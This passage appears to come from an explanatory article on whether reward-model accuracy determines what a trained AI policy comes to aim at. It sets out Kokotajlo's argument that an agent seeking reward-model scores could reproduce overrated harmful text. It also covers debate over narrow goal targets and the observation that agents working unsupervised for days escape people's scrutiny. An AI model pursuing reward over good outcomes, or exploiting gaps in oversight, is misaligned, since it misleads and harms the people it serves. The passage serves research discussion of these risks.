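Even a perfect judge would not determine what a policy learns from its scores. In response to Barnett, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, distinguished several aims a trained agent might have. It might aim for whatever the reward model scores highly, for whatever it would score highly if nobody had tampered with it, or for outcomes that are actually good for people. All three could earn the same reward in ordinary training. Kokotajlo argues that if an agent with either of the first two aims later read a paper containing a harmful passage that the reward model overrates, it would have reason to reproduce the passage, even after training had ended and even if the harm was obvious.

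Better models do not necessarily make the right goal more likely. One commenter noted that a model that represents the world better makes every goal easier to specify, including undesirable ones, so the outcome depends on how easy the right goal is to learn compared with the others. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point, in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that human concepts may become entangled with an AI's drives, but "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target".

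Others think this demands too much or claims too much knowledge of what models want. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that training might produce strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, but he finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Another commenter asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Barnett's own evidence is behavioural. In his experience, language models usually do what their users intend.

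This behaviour is better evidence about a policy's aims than an agreement rate, which describes only the judge. This evidence is strongest where people can see the results and object to them. People who read a chat model's answers will often notice the difference between scoring well with the judge and serving the user. They have far fewer chances to notice it when an agent works for days without supervision.
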